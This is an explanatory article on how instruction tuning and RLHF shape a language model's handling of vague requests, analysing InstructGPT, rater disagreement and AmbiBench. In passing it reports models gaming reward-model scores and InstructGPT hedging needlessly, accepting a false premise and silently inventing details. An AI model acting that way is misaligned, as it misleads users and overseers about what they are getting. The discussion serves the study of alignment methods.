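# How instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback handle vague requests

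## Vague requests and the two training methods

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are methods of training a large language model to act as an assistant. After its initial training on text from the web, a model can only continue a piece of text. In instruction tuning, developers train it to imitate example answers to requests. In RLHF, they train it to write answers that people prefer. The leading assistants have gone through some form of both.

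People often leave out part of what they want from an assistant, sometimes for brevity and sometimes without noticing. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a set of deliberately incomplete tasks for AI agents, gives the example "List top customers." A manager who types this may mean the customers who spend the most or the ones who order most often. If she means the second and the assistant ranks them by revenue without saying so, the list still looks finished, and she may discover the mismatch late or never. The harm grows when the assistant carries out a long job by itself, because every later step builds on the wrong assumption.

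People often claim that models trained only to imitate example answers do well on clear tasks but badly on vague ones, and that training on human preferences fixes this. Some critics argue that the choice of training examples matters more than the method. Others argue that preference training, as developers usually do it, discourages the model from asking users what they meant. Judging between these views requires some care with terms because researchers use the word "ambiguous" for several different things.

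### Kinds of vagueness

A request is ambiguous when the user could have meant two or more different things by it. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, add that these readings must lead to different answers. In their example, a user asks a film database to "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget." The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and each reading requires a different database query.

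A request is underspecified when it lacks information that a good answer needs. Pu and colleagues give another example, "Book a reasonable flight", which omits the budget even though its grammar is clear and none of its words has two senses. They sort such gaps by what is missing: the goal (what to produce), a constraint (a threshold or a limit), an input (which file or database) or the context (which team "the team" is).

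*AmbigNLG* (Niwa and Iso, 2024) describes the same problem in terms of sets. Each instruction has a set of valid outputs, and some subset of these is what the user actually wants. The instruction is clear when the two sets are the same. If someone asks for a summary without specifying length, style or theme, many texts satisfy the instruction, but most of them aren't what the person had in mind. A model can therefore follow an underspecified instruction and still fail the user, and this failure is hard to catch with a test that only checks whether the model did as told.

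A vague request is different from a clear task with an unclear input. Someone who asks whom "her" refers to in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone" has said exactly what they want, but the sentence does not contain the answer. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to distinguish unclear inputs from task ambiguity, which is uncertainty about which task the person is asking for. In the paper's tests, a sentence such as "The duck is in the canyon" is labelled X, and the label might mean that the sentence mentions an animal or that it mentions an outdoor place. A model that handles the pronoun question well shows that it can recognise an unanswerable question, but not that it can work out what a user wants, which is the ability that vague requests require.

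The line between ambiguous and underspecified requests is less clear. "Who was the president?" is underspecified because it lacks a year, but it could equally be called ambiguous, with a separate reading for every president. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, class it as ambiguous, under unspecified time. Published classifications disagree on harder cases too. The survey *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents* (Tanjim, In and colleagues, 2025) cites a question about the real name of Gwen Stacy in a Spider-Man film, which one research group classed as missing a detail and another as a gap between literal and implied meaning. It also includes a prompt in the style of Tamkin and colleagues that withholds the name of the category. A later benchmark classes that prompt as a self-contradiction. Two studies of "ambiguity" may therefore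 have tested rather different skills.

Many omissions do no harm, but the wording alone is not enough to tell which ones do. To find out, Pu and colleagues delete a detail from a complete task and run an agent on the remainder several times. They call the omission critical if every run fails, divergent if some runs succeed but the runs end in different states, and benign if the agent reliably fills the gap. They discard deletions that leave a complete but different task, such as cutting "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" down to "Find me all users".

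Such a classification depends on the agent as well as the request. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) takes this dependence further, with a prompt that instructs a model to seek clarification only when at least two plausible readings lead to different answers that the model can reliably give. A model that can reliably answer under only one reading should give that answer. By this definition, the same question can call for a clarifying question from a well-informed model and a direct answer from a poorly informed one.

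### What a model can do with a vague request

A model that receives a vague request can guess the most likely reading, write one answer that covers several readings, ask the user, or decline. A question from *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) can be used to compare these options: "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?" The question is vague because the University of Louisville has a men's team and a women's team.

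Guessing does the user no harm when the guess is right. When it is wrong, the user gets an answer to a question they did not ask, and Su and Cardie point out that the assumption behind it stays hidden and can carry over into later decisions. How much this matters depends on what the model does with its guess. A wrong basketball total is a nuisance, but OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives a hypothetical example in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

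A model that guesses can still state its guess, however. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), on AI agents that write long research answers, distinguishes agents that show no sign of noticing a gap from agents that state an assumption and proceed. Stating the assumption ("taking this to mean the men's team") adds a few words to the answer and gives the reader a chance to object. It helps less with the deleted files, because the user can object only after the files are gone.

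A covering answer gives the total for each team. The user gets what they wanted without a second exchange, but has to read more and pick out the relevant part, which is awkward on a small screen and worse through a loudspeaker. Some readings, such as the two film queries, have no natural merged form, so Saparina and Lapata have their model list each reading with its own answer, up to five pairs. In *AQuA*, a dataset of questions about images, Jang and Kim (2026) choose the response by the number of candidate objects. Their model should infer the object when only one stands out, list the answers when there are two or three, and ask for clarification when there are five or more.

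Asking a clarifying question lets the user choose what the request means. Tanjim and colleagues rate asking as no risk if wrong, silently rewriting the request as high risk, and giving an answer that covers several interpretations as low risk. Those ratings are fair if the only risk is a mistaken answer. Pu and colleagues point out that questions also interrupt the user, halt the work until a reply comes, and erode trust when there are too many. These drawbacks are small in a chat, but when an agent is supposed to work unattended for hours, a question at the wrong moment can waste much of the time the agent was meant to save.

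A model that declines a vague request gives the user at most a hint about what to add. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention as a refusal to answer and treats it as a range of behaviours, some of which combine refusal with a tentative answer. Declining is more appropriate when the model does not know the answer than when the request is vague. *What Is a Clarification?* reserves it for cases in which the model has no reliable answer under any reading, and if one word from the user would make the request clear, asking is better than refusing.

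Berant and colleagues put the first three options on one scale. They score a conversation as

$$R = \text{accuracy} - a \cdot (\text{questions asked}) - b \cdot (\text{words in the final answer}),$$

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100, *a* is the cost of one question and *b* the cost of one word. (They write α and β for the two costs.) If a question raises expected accuracy by δ points, it pays to ask when *a* is smaller than δ. A covering answer that adds *m* words pays when *b* · *m* is smaller than δ.

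Suppose that seven in ten people who ask about Louisville mean the men's team, and that the model knows both totals. Before any deduction for length, guessing earns 70 points on average and asking or giving both totals earns 100, so a question is worthwhile if its burden on the user amounts to less than 30 points. If 95 in 100 mean the men's team, the gain is only 5 points, and guessing will often be better. No single response is best for all vague requests, and a model that asks every time handles them badly too. The formula treats all wrong answers as equally bad, so it would need another term to distinguish giving a wrong total from emptying a user's desktop.

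### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning changes how a model responds even to very simple prompts. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example "What is the capital of France?" An untuned model may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, since lists of such questions are common on the web. A tuned model answers that the capital is Paris.

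The training data consist of requests and demonstrations, a demonstration being an example answer for the model to imitate. Write *x* for the request and *y* for the demonstration, which consists of *T* tokens (words or pieces of words). The model, with adjustable parameters θ, assigns a probability π to each possible next token. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstration:

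$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each term is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the next token of the demonstration, based on the request and the tokens before it. A token given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token given one in a hundred adds 4.6. The first training on web text uses the same loss, except that here only the tokens of the answer count, so the model does not learn to write users' requests.

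For conversations with several turns, developers also choose whether to count every assistant turn in the loss or only the last one. If a demonstration has the assistant ask a clarifying question and then answer, counting only the last turn, used alone, gives the model the question to read but does not train it to ask.

### RLHF and its relatives

RLHF adds a judgement of quality. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. Most later versions of RLHF build on its sequence of steps.

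Developers first tune a model on demonstrations, as above. They then have this model write several answers to the same request and ask raters to rank them. A rater is a person who compares or scores answers for training, and is usually not the person who wrote the request. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to infer what the writer had intended and to skip requests whose task was very unclear. Each rater ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yielded between six and 36 pairs per ranking.

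The pairs serve to train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. Developers usually build it from the instruction-tuned model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. The link between scores and human choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a rater chooses answer $y_c$ over the rejected answer $y_r$ to

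$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where φ stands for the reward model's own parameters. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big).$$

If both answers score the same, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. For a full ranking, Ouyang and colleagues average the loss over all the pairs in the ranking.

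In the last step the instruction-tuned model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores are only a stand-in for human judgement. A model that chases them without restraint finds answers that score well and that people would not in fact like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

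$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ r_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

The expectation averages over requests *x* from a training set *D* and answers *y* that the model writes. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was before, the penalty on that answer is 2.3β. Averaged over answers, the penalty equals β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, while a small β lets it change more to increase reward. Ouyang and colleagues also tried adding a term that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary web text well.

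Instruction tuning scores each token against a fixed text, while RLHF scores a whole answer that the model wrote and can push the model away from bad answers as well as towards good ones. In the standard set-up, each episode consists of one request and one answer, so RLHF scores a clarifying question before any user has replied to it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works towards the same objective from the same kind of pairs but does without a separate reward model. It keeps the pairwise loss above but replaces the reward model's score with *s*, which is β times the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training:

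$$s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_c) - s(y_r)\big).$$

Because it learns from the same comparisons, DPO counts together with RLHF as preference training.

Training on checkable answers is also reinforcement learning, but the reward comes from an automatic check instead of a human rater. For instance, a program might check whether the final number in a mathematics problem is right. Since 2024, this method has made up a fast-growing share of the work developers do after a model's initial training, so a current assistant has usually been shaped by imitation, preference training and automatic checks.

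### What the comparison is between

RLHF normally begins where instruction tuning ends. Lambert writes that modern models trained with RLHF always go through instruction tuning first. A fair comparison of the two methods therefore measures one instruction-tuned model before and after preference training. Comparing two unrelated models, one with RLHF and one without, mixes in every other difference between them. Even the fair comparison doesn't fully isolate the training method, because by the second measurement the model has also learned from additional requests and human work.

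The demonstrations still influence the model after the first step. The drift penalty helps keep the final model close to the instruction-tuned one, and Ouyang and colleagues report that most of the answers their raters compared came from models trained only on demonstrations. If those models rarely ask clarifying questions, raters have few chances to prefer one.

The term "instruction tuning" covers very different kinds of data. Some early collections, including FLAN and T0, added written instructions to existing public datasets for language tasks such as classification and question answering. Researchers had mostly built these datasets around tasks that a program can score. But the instructions are sometimes unclear. Niwa and Iso quote one from another public collection that reads, in full, "Your task is to summarize them." The person who wrote the reference summary had already chosen its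 length and style, and a model trained on the pair learns to make the same choices without comment.

Hired writers produced the demonstrations for InstructGPT by answering requests that customers had sent to OpenAI's models, along with some they had made up themselves. The FLAN models and the first-stage InstructGPT model are both "instruction-tuned", but only InstructGPT was trained on answers written by people who had worked out what a real customer probably wanted.

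More recent collections rely largely on answers from other models. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, uses about a million examples, most of them generated by models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Lambert lists the Llama 3 family among the models Meta trained with RLHF. A model that imitates answers from RLHF-trained models indirectly picks up some of the raters' preferences, even if its own developers collect no comparisons. Its behaviour on vague requests is therefore poor evidence of what imitation achieves without human feedback.

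## The view that human feedback closes the gap

In an appendix on future work in *Instructive Decoding*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) plainly state the view that human feedback repairs a weakness of instruction tuning. They write that instruction tuning prepares a model to answer clear-cut queries precisely, "but its prowess diminishes when faced with ambiguous or vague questions," whereas RLHF enables a model to interpret less defined queries much as people intend them. They cite no study for either claim and test neither. They propose a way to keep an instruction-tuned model closer to its instructions while it writes, and tested it on models trained on demonstrations alone. In the same appendix, they leave highly ambiguous tasks to future research.

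Evidence for this claim has to do more than show that RLHF improves answers. If RLHF improves them equally on all requests, the vague ones stay as far behind as before. Let *Q* be the average quality of a model's answers to one kind of request, as judged by the people who made the requests. The claim then says that

$$Q^{\text{vague}}_{\text{RLHF}} - Q^{\text{vague}}_{\text{IT}} \;>\; Q^{\text{clear}}_{\text{RLHF}} - Q^{\text{clear}}_{\text{IT}},$$

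where IT stands for the same model after instruction tuning only. A direct test needs all four quantities. InstructGPT, the main evidence for the view, supplies something less than that, but it comes from real requests and the effect is large.

### InstructGPT's requests and rules

Ouyang and colleagues took most of their requests from customers trying out OpenAI's models on its website. About 57% of these requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or answers to questions, the main tasks in most public datasets. One example the researchers invented to resemble real requests is "What are 10 science fiction books I should read next?" A good answer depends on what the user likes and has already read, but the request doesn't include this information.

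Requests like this are common. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to classify 3,580 queries from five collections that researchers use to test language models. GPT-4o labelled 76% of them open-ended, 19% subjective and 18% incomplete (a query could have several labels), but under 2% ambiguous in the narrow sense of having several meanings. Most open-ended requests count as unclear on Niwa and Iso's definition, because many valid outputs would not satisfy the user. A test on ordinary requests is therefore largely a test on vague ones, which is the best reason to count InstructGPT's results in favour of the view.

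A team of about 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked the answers and later judged the finished models. The three training sets differed in where the requests came from and how long they were:

| Training set | Requests written by contractors | Requests from customers | Median length of a request (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 283 |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 | 64 |
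| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 62 |

Under the written rules for the final evaluation, raters should favour an answer to the question the user "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". An output should not assume that "football" means American football or that "the president" is the American one. If an instruction is too confusing, the output should ask for clarification and explain what is confusing. An output should also not invent context. For example, a polite reply to an email should not say that the user is free next weekend unless the user mentioned it.

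Raters used these rules to judge finished models. The training rules changed during the project and put helpfulness first, whereas the evaluation rules usually ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above it. Ouyang and colleagues do not reproduce the training rules, so it is unclear whether they included the line about clarification when raters ranked the answers used to train the reward model.

Ranking could plausibly help with vague requests. A demonstration contains a single answer, based on the writer's unstated guess about what the user meant. A rater who sees several answers can compare different guesses and rank the most likely one first.

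Raters compared each model's outputs with those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 trained only on the demonstrations. They preferred InstructGPT of the same size in 73.4% of comparisons, but preferred two other GPT-3 models of that size, which the researchers had tuned on the public collections T0 and FLAN, in only 26.8% and 29.8%. Each figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Raters also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to an untuned GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. They found the InstructGPT models less likely than GPT-3 to miss the task altogether.

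### Dividing the gain

The win rates allow a rough division of the gain between better data and preference training. The Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a win rate, also works in reverse. A win rate *w* corresponds to a score difference of

$$\ln \frac{w}{1-w}.$$

With the demonstration-trained baseline set to zero, the T0 model scores −1.00, the FLAN model −0.86 and InstructGPT +1.02. InstructGPT is therefore 1.88 above FLAN. Replacing the public collection with contractors' demonstrations accounts for 0.86 of that gap, a little under half, and preference training accounts for the rest. The gap between T0 and InstructGPT splits about evenly between the two.

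The arithmetic is only approximate. If it were exact, raters would prefer InstructGPT to the FLAN model 87% of the time, but in direct comparisons they preferred it 78% of the time. Even so, the part due to data is large, and it came from fewer than 13,000 demonstration requests, compared with roughly a million examples for each public collection. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the difference to the public collections' focus on tasks that suit automatic scoring and their narrower range of inputs. They trained the baseline without human comparisons of answers, although they used their reward model to choose among versions of it.

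Preference training probably contributed less to the improvement than it is credited with. Customers wrote 11% of the requests in the demonstration set, but 80% of those in the comparison set and all of those in the reinforcement learning set. Many of the contractors' requests consisted of an instruction followed by several worked examples, which leave little doubt about the task. These help explain why the median request was 283 tokens long in the demonstration set but 49 in the final test. The baseline was therefore trained on few short customer requests, the kind raters tested it on, whereas InstructGPT was trained on tens of thousands. A model trained on demonstrations for the same customer requests might have done much better than the baseline, but Ouyang and colleagues did not train one.

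Two smaller differences also complicate the comparison. The baseline went through the demonstrations 16 times, while the model from which reinforcement learning started went through them twice, with some ordinary web text mixed in, so the baseline is not quite the model that became InstructGPT. InstructGPT's final training used about 12 times as much computation as the baseline's training.

The contractors who wrote demonstrations already had the same instruction to infer the user's intent as those who ranked answers. The comparison stage did clearly add coverage of many more real requests. That broader coverage can fairly be counted as a benefit of RLHF if ranking answers takes less work than writing them, but saving labor doesn't show that a model can't learn to handle vague requests by imitation.

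### Unclear requests in the data

InstructGPT's data contain far fewer vague requests if "vague" means that the user's intent is hard to make out. Contractors marked 5.1% of demonstration requests and 7.9% of comparison requests as ambiguous. They skipped very unclear requests, so the hardest cases would have dropped out before training.

In the final test set they marked 7.9% of requests as having unclear intent, too few for the overall win rate of 73.4% to reveal much about them. If InstructGPT won only half of its comparisons on these requests, meaning that preference training had not helped there at all, a win rate of 75.4% on the rest would still produce the overall figure. If it won every comparison on the unclear requests, 71.1% on the rest would be enough.

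Ouyang and colleagues break down their results by model size, by group of raters and, in one safety test, by how toxic the prompt was. Neither their paper nor its appendices report results by ambiguity or clarity of intent, so the study that people would most naturally cite for the inequality at the start of this section does not test it.

One of their comparisons comes close to testing the claim. The researchers repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to the older GPT-3 models. These prompts read less like instructions, and the researchers note that the user's intent is unclear in some of them. If preference training helped most where intent is unclear, InstructGPT's lead might have been larger on these prompts. The results did not change significantly, and the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because customers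 had written these prompts to suit GPT-3 and often included cues, such as the first items of a list, that make the task clearer.

### Raters and users

The people who rated InstructGPT's outputs had not written the requests. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a user's intention may differ from what a rater infers from the prompt alone, and that raters could not see where a prompt came from or how the customer would use the output. The two groups also had different backgrounds. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35. Most of the customers came off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees and so leaned towards those employees' networks.

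Anyone can check whether a summary has two paragraphs, but when a request is vague, raters have to guess what the user wanted. A rater can tell that ten recommended science fiction novels exist and are well regarded, but not that the user finished eight of them years ago. A model that learned to name the ten most famous titles might please raters but disappoint many users. The final evaluation would still count this as a success, because its judges, like the raters, wouldn't know what the users had already read.

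Malaviya and colleagues measured how much this missing information affects verdicts. They took queries that lacked context and had language models write follow-up questions with plausible answers, such as a traveller's budget or a reader's level of expertise. Human raters then compared three pairs of models on 100 queries per pair. The winner stayed the same in all three pairs when only the raters saw the added context, but changed in two when the models saw it too. In one of those two, raters preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40% without context, excluding a few queries on which they reached no majority, but preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33% when both they and the models had context.

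The first result is somewhat reassuring for those who rely on outside raters. However, a reward model learns from individual verdicts, and many of these can change even when the overall winner stays the same. The reversals also mean that the model raters prefer on a vague request may not serve users best once they have explained what they mean. Because the added context was invented, the study did not measure how well raters guess what real users want.

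Raters also often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two sets of human comparisons, drawn mainly from real conversations with chatbots, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one set and 24% in the other. The researchers read a sample of these disagreements and found that an underspecified request contributed to about a fifth of them. For example, when the request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server," one answer described the server in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both readings are reasonable, so a single rater's choice between them is better evidence of the rater's preference than of what the user wanted.

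To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most of their comparisons, so disagreements like this seldom showed up in their data. When they did measure agreement, it was about 73%. Collecting more votes does not solve the problem if the reward model's scores don't reflect the split. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict disagreement among raters from the gap between a reward model's two scores, assuming that a small gap meant a contested pair. Standard reward models did slightly worse than chance, even when trained on every rater's vote. A model needs some signal that a request has two defensible readings to decide when to ask for clarification, and that signal had largely disappeared before reinforcement learning began. Reward models that predict a spread of scores instead of a single number did better than chance, which suggests that the loss comes from the usual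 reward model design rather than from human feedback itself.

Much of the disagreement between raters had nothing to do with how they interpreted the request. Answer length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in one set and 44% in the other. Malaviya and colleagues likewise found that raters without context cited style, tone or length somewhat more often to justify their choices. Some of InstructGPT's lead over the baseline may therefore reflect a style that raters liked rather than a better grasp of what users wanted, and the published win rates do not separate the two.

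It is also unclear whose judgement the raters expressed. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgements to new cases, raters who supply independent evidence, and raters who have authority as representatives of the public. InstructGPT's raters seem to fit the first description best, since OpenAI selected contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers, wrote their instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. If so, RLHF taught InstructGPT OpenAI's policy for vague requests, as the contractors understood it. Any benefit to users would then come as much from that policy as from the training method.

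Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no settled preference and construct one on the spot, and that different people interpret the same question differently. When they removed the least consistent raters from the data, the majority judgement of whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Judgements of harm involve contested values, so this figure does not apply directly to a choice between two flight itineraries. But the same problems could arise wherever a request gives raters little information.

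Developers can narrow the gap by asking users themselves to compare replies. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better, and presumes that these choices train later reward models. The user knows what the request meant because they made it. InstructGPT's results come from an earlier arrangement in which the people judging replies lacked that knowledge.

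### Hedging, false premises and invented details

A model that had learned to handle vague requests would also recognise clear ones, but Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT sometimes did not. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed several possibilities. The model gave a covering answer to a question that had one good answer, which is that the pumpkin would almost certainly be destroyed. The researchers suspect this happened partly because they told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model may have learned to favour hedging in general.

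The model also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories, including that a sock helps the brain leave its altered state, before adding that no hard evidence supported them. A person trying to work out what the user needed would have questioned the request. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this failure to the small number of such prompts in the training data. They expected that collecting examples designed to provoke both faults would greatly reduce them. Neither fault is therefore an argument against human feedback in principle, but both suggest that InstructGPT had learned patterns specific to its training data rather than a general ability to judge what a request leaves open.

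Another sample prompt asked for a shopping list based on a stuffed zucchini recipe that gave almost no quantities. The contractor's demonstration listed only the ingredients. InstructGPT's list specified eight zucchini, a pound of beef and eight ounces of mushrooms, and it began with a stray baking instruction. Quantities make a shopping list more useful, so InstructGPT's list was better than the contractor's in that respect, but the model had invented the amounts without indicating this. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate particular behaviours or a range of tasks and did not count how often each fault occurred, so the samples do not show how common the faults were.

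### A later comparison

A more recent experiment found a much smaller gain from preference training. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compares a baseline model, a model trained on curated demonstrations, and a model trained on the demonstrations and then on comparisons using DPO. Human assessors preferred the demonstration-only model to the baseline in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%; in the rest, they declared a tie or rejected both answers. They preferred the DPO model to the baseline in 45.8% of judgements and the baseline in 12.7%. When assessors compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the DPO model more often, but the margin was too small to rule out chance. DPO made the answers to some prompts worse.

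These figures don't contradict InstructGPT's, since the experiment used DPO instead of RLHF and only 148 prompts, which may not have come from real users. They do suggest that preference training can add much less when the demonstrations are good. The published results are grouped by the team that supplied the prompts, not by how vague each prompt was, so they cannot show whether responses to vague prompts improved more.

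## The view that the training examples matter more than the method

If good demonstrations leave preference training little to add, a model may learn to handle vague requests mainly from the examples it trains on. On this view, instruction-tuned models struggle with such requests because nearly all their examples make the task clear, and developers could fix this by adding unclear ones, without changing the method. A full test would compare the effect of changing the examples with the effect of changing the method, holding the other fixed each time. Researchers have mostly changed the examples and kept the method fixed.

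The main evidence comes from AmbiBench, the benchmark that Tamkin and colleagues built to measure task ambiguity.

### How AmbiBench works

AmbiBench has six tasks. In each, a person or a model labels short sentences X or Y according to one feature. The features come in three pairs: human or animal with indoor or outdoor location, the presence of a religious leader with the gender of the pronoun, and the presence of a proper noun with the presence of negation. A template combines both features of a pair in every sentence, so either one could explain the label.

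An item made from the benchmark's word lists could look like this:

| Sentence | Animal? | Outdoor place? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The duck is in the canyon | Yes | Yes | X |
| The director is in the museum | No | No | Y |
| The hiker is in the meadow | No | Yes | ? |

The two labels fit the rules "X means an animal" and "X means an outdoor place" equally well. The hiker example shows which rule is right, because its label is Y under the animal rule and X under the place rule.

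One test consists of such items, with an instruction above the sentences. The informative version names the feature: "Output 'X' if the sentence contains an animal and 'Y' otherwise." The redacted version replaces the feature with "[category withheld]". Nobody can deduce the answer from a redacted instruction, so the best possible average is 50%. Each model answered 720 prompts with each version, with the layout, the order of the examples and the meaning of X randomised.

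The other test redacts the instruction throughout and gives more examples. The participant labels 20 sentences in a row and sees the correct label after each one. The same hidden feature determines every label. Because the two features vary independently, each new sentence has an even chance of getting different labels under the two rules.

This makes it possible to work out how well anyone could do. Take a learner who knows the two candidate features and uses every clue. After the first labelled sentence, one rule for each feature remains. The two are still tied before sentence *n* with probability $(1/2)^{n-2}$. If they are tied, the new sentence separates them half the time, and the learner then has to guess and is wrong half the time. The chance of a correct label on sentence *n* is therefore

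$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - 2^{-n},$$

or 50% on the first sentence, 75% on the second and 97% on the fifth. Tamkin and colleagues compare participants with a slightly weaker ideal, a "Bayesian oracle" that performs at chance until the examples settle the task. By the same reasoning, it would reach 94% on the fifth sentence.

### Results for people and models

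When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. Two large OpenAI models trained on human feedback data, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, did almost as well. All the other models did fairly poorly, including plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 (davinci), AI21's 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 Jumbo, the instruction-tuned T0++ and OpenAI's smaller feedback-trained models. The human scores come from only 33 people, each of whom answered one prompt, so each task had five or six participants.

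With the redacted instruction, people and many of the models scored about 50%. However, people labelled every sentence correctly when negation was the hidden feature, apparently because a "not" stood out to them. The prompts look the same when the proper noun decides the label, and assuming that negation decides it then gives the wrong answer. A strong default can therefore look like skill if a test happens to favour it.

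In the 20-sentence test, text-davinci-002 did best and clearly outperformed the 96 human participants. The humans did about as well as Jurassic-1 Jumbo and curie, a plain OpenAI model with 6.7 billion parameters. T0++ often answered with a noun when the prompt used arrows between sentences and labels, and it performed near chance when the prompt used a question-and-answer layout. Every model fell well short of the oracle. Tamkin and colleagues warn against reading text-davinci-002's result as superhuman performance, since the participants may have been tired or distracted.

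Feedback training lowered accuracy in models the size of curie and greatly raised it in models the size of davinci. Without it, curie also beat davinci, which is many times larger. The smaller models had learned to answer with X or Y by the end of the sequence, so formatting errors don't explain their low scores. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that neither size nor human feedback data is enough without the other.

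Even the best models often couldn't name the rule they were following. When asked for the withheld category after 20 examples, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 sometimes named it correctly if it was religious leaders or proper nouns, but they struggled with the other four features. An assistant with this weakness could interpret a vague request correctly and still be unable to tell the user what it had assumed.

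### What kind of feedback training the models had

In the abstract of the conference version, Tamkin and colleagues credit these results to size combined with "reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)". They used the looser phrase "training with human feedback data" in the abstract of the earlier preprint. That phrase is the accurate one, because OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF.

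OpenAI described its training methods in an online index of its models. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, used the index to reconstruct how the models were related:

| Model | Built on | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | – | None |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
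| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | RLHF |

FeedME is supervised training on demonstrations written by people and on model answers that human labelers "rated 7/7" for overall quality, according to the wording quoted in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023). The model learns by imitation, and human judgement affects only what it imitates. Even an answer rated six is left out of the training set. The model never learns which of two answers people preferred, and no signal pushes it away from bad answers. The index entry does not specify which models wrote the top-rated answers, so RLHF may have had an indirect influence if OpenAI used RLHF-trained models to produce them.

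The large gap between davinci and text-davinci-002 is therefore not evidence for RLHF. It isn't a clean measure of imitation either, because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, whose training data included billions of lines of source code, rather than on davinci. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the plain and feedback-trained models may differ in size and training data. The older text-davinci-001 would have been a closer match for davinci, but they discuss no results for it. OpenAI's index also lists the smaller text-curie-001 under FeedME, so the drop in accuracy at that scale doesn't show that RLHF harms small models.

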